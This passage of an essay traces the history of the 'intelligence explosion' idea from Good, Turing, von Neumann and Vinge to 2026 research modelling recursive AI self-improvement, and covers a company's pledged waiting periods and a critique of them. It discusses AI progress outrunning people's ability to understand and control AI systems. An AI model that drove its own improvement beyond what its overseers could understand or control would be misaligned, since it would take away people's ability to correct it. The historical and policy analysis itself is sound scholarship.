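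The rest of Vinge's notes support the second account. Ten of the 32 refer to fiction, and none to anything by Turing, von Neumann, Wiener or Ashby. For his claim that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" had spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, he cited four works: two pieces of fiction by others, his own story about the chimpanzee, and his *Omni* column. He suggested that science fiction writers had felt the effects first, because their job was to describe in detail what technology might do, and they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

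Part of the argument appeared in science fiction well before Good. Campbell, the editor who turned down Vinge's sequel, published "The Last Evolution" in 1932, in which machines create better machines and eventually succeed mankind. Yudkowsky has said he found his vocation as a teenager when he read a collection of Vinge's stories. He later took up Good's paper as a foundation for his argument.

Good's work had little effect at first, which also counts against a continuous tradition. He returned to the subject in 1970 and proposed an association to study the social consequences of superior machines. Hardly anyone seems to have taken up that discussion until about 2012, when researchers who already believed in the intelligence explosion looked for earlier work on it.

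Science fiction also drew on these writers. Good and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and in the accompanying novel (1968) Arthur C. Clarke credited them with a future breakthrough in neural networks. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem discussed Ashby's intelligence amplifier in a 1964 book about the future of technology. A writer who got the idea from fiction in the 1970s may therefore have got it indirectly from a cyberneticist without knowing it.

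I think the two accounts are right about different people. Writers on the intelligence explosion have quoted Good's argument and tried to repair its gaps since at least 1993, so he is an ancestor in the full sense. Von Neumann seems to have been added almost entirely in retrospect. Nobody seems to have got the idea of superhuman machines from Ulam's sentence, and Vinge was already using the word "singularity" before he quoted it. Turing influenced the whole field of AI, but later writers did not need his remarks on machines taking control and mostly added them for support. Wiener also had influence, mainly on people who work on giving machines the right goals.

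### The intelligence explosion in 2025 and 2026

Good used "intelligence explosion" for one particular runaway process that would follow the first ultraintelligent machine. By 2025 the phrase had become an ordinary term in AI policy. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* used it for a period in which AI compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Ord (2026) used the plural in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

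The most prominent recent use is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to develop modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It could begin once AI systems do most AI research, which might happen before any machine surpasses people at everything.

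Chan and colleagues also quantify the premise Good left out as r, the returns to research effort. When r is 1, the extra research that better AI makes possible exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. In the simplest model of this kind, each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, which is 19 per cent longer if r is 0.8 and 21 per cent shorter if r is 1.5.

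Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today's within about 18 months. But r must eventually fall, because staying above 1 forever would produce another infinity point. They stress that the estimates are very uncertain and that shortages of computing power or data might slow progress. They also say that productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion, though automation "might soon trigger one", a more cautious claim than Good's "unquestionably".

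Some later writings on AI are only partly accurate about what the pioneers said. Chan and colleagues cite Good, and a 1951 talk by Turing, for the statement that computer scientists have long expected AI systems to design ever-better successors, which would then outnumber and outperform people. Good did argue this. Turing said in his talk that machines would outstrip us, but not that they would design their successors. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly credits both men with seeing that AI would speed up AI research. Turing's 1950 remark that machines could help write their own programs is closer to that idea than his talk is, but it is not about research speeding up.

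Other recent references to Good contain smaller slips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* says that he introduced the idea in 1965, though he had already published it in his 1959 report on perceptrons. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the famous passage to 1964, which is defensible because Good finished revising the paper that May. But it also says the explosion would follow "the first smarter-than-human machine". Good's definition was much stricter, and his conclusion is much less secure for a machine that is only slightly smarter than a person.

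Von Neumann and Vinge have largely dropped out of this literature, along with the word "Singularity". Chan and colleagues cite neither man in their main text. Lermen (2026), in a preprint on the automation of AI research, traces the argument from Good to work by Yudkowsky and others without going through von Neumann. Writers seem to choose ancestors to suit their subject, citing von Neumann to explain a break in history and needing only Good to model a feedback loop. Olson (2026), reporting on the September paper for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, used "AI pioneers" to refer to Hinton and his co-authors.

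Heads of AI companies now discuss the loop without mentioning its history. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this "recursive self-improvement" and cited recent posts by OpenAI and by Anthropic, the company he runs, as support. His concern that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems closely resembles Wiener's argument of 1960, but he names neither Wiener nor Good in that passage. Earlier in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had criticised people who discussed the risks of AI in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", which may be one reason he doesn't speak of a Singularity.

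Hinton gave a simpler explanation for the renewed interest. According to 董's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

The idea has since begun to affect what companies promise. In November, Amodei announced a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a first step towards a speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research to make future AI more capable. Häggström (2026) called this promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that once self-improvement took off, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case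 the waiting periods would total 84 days.
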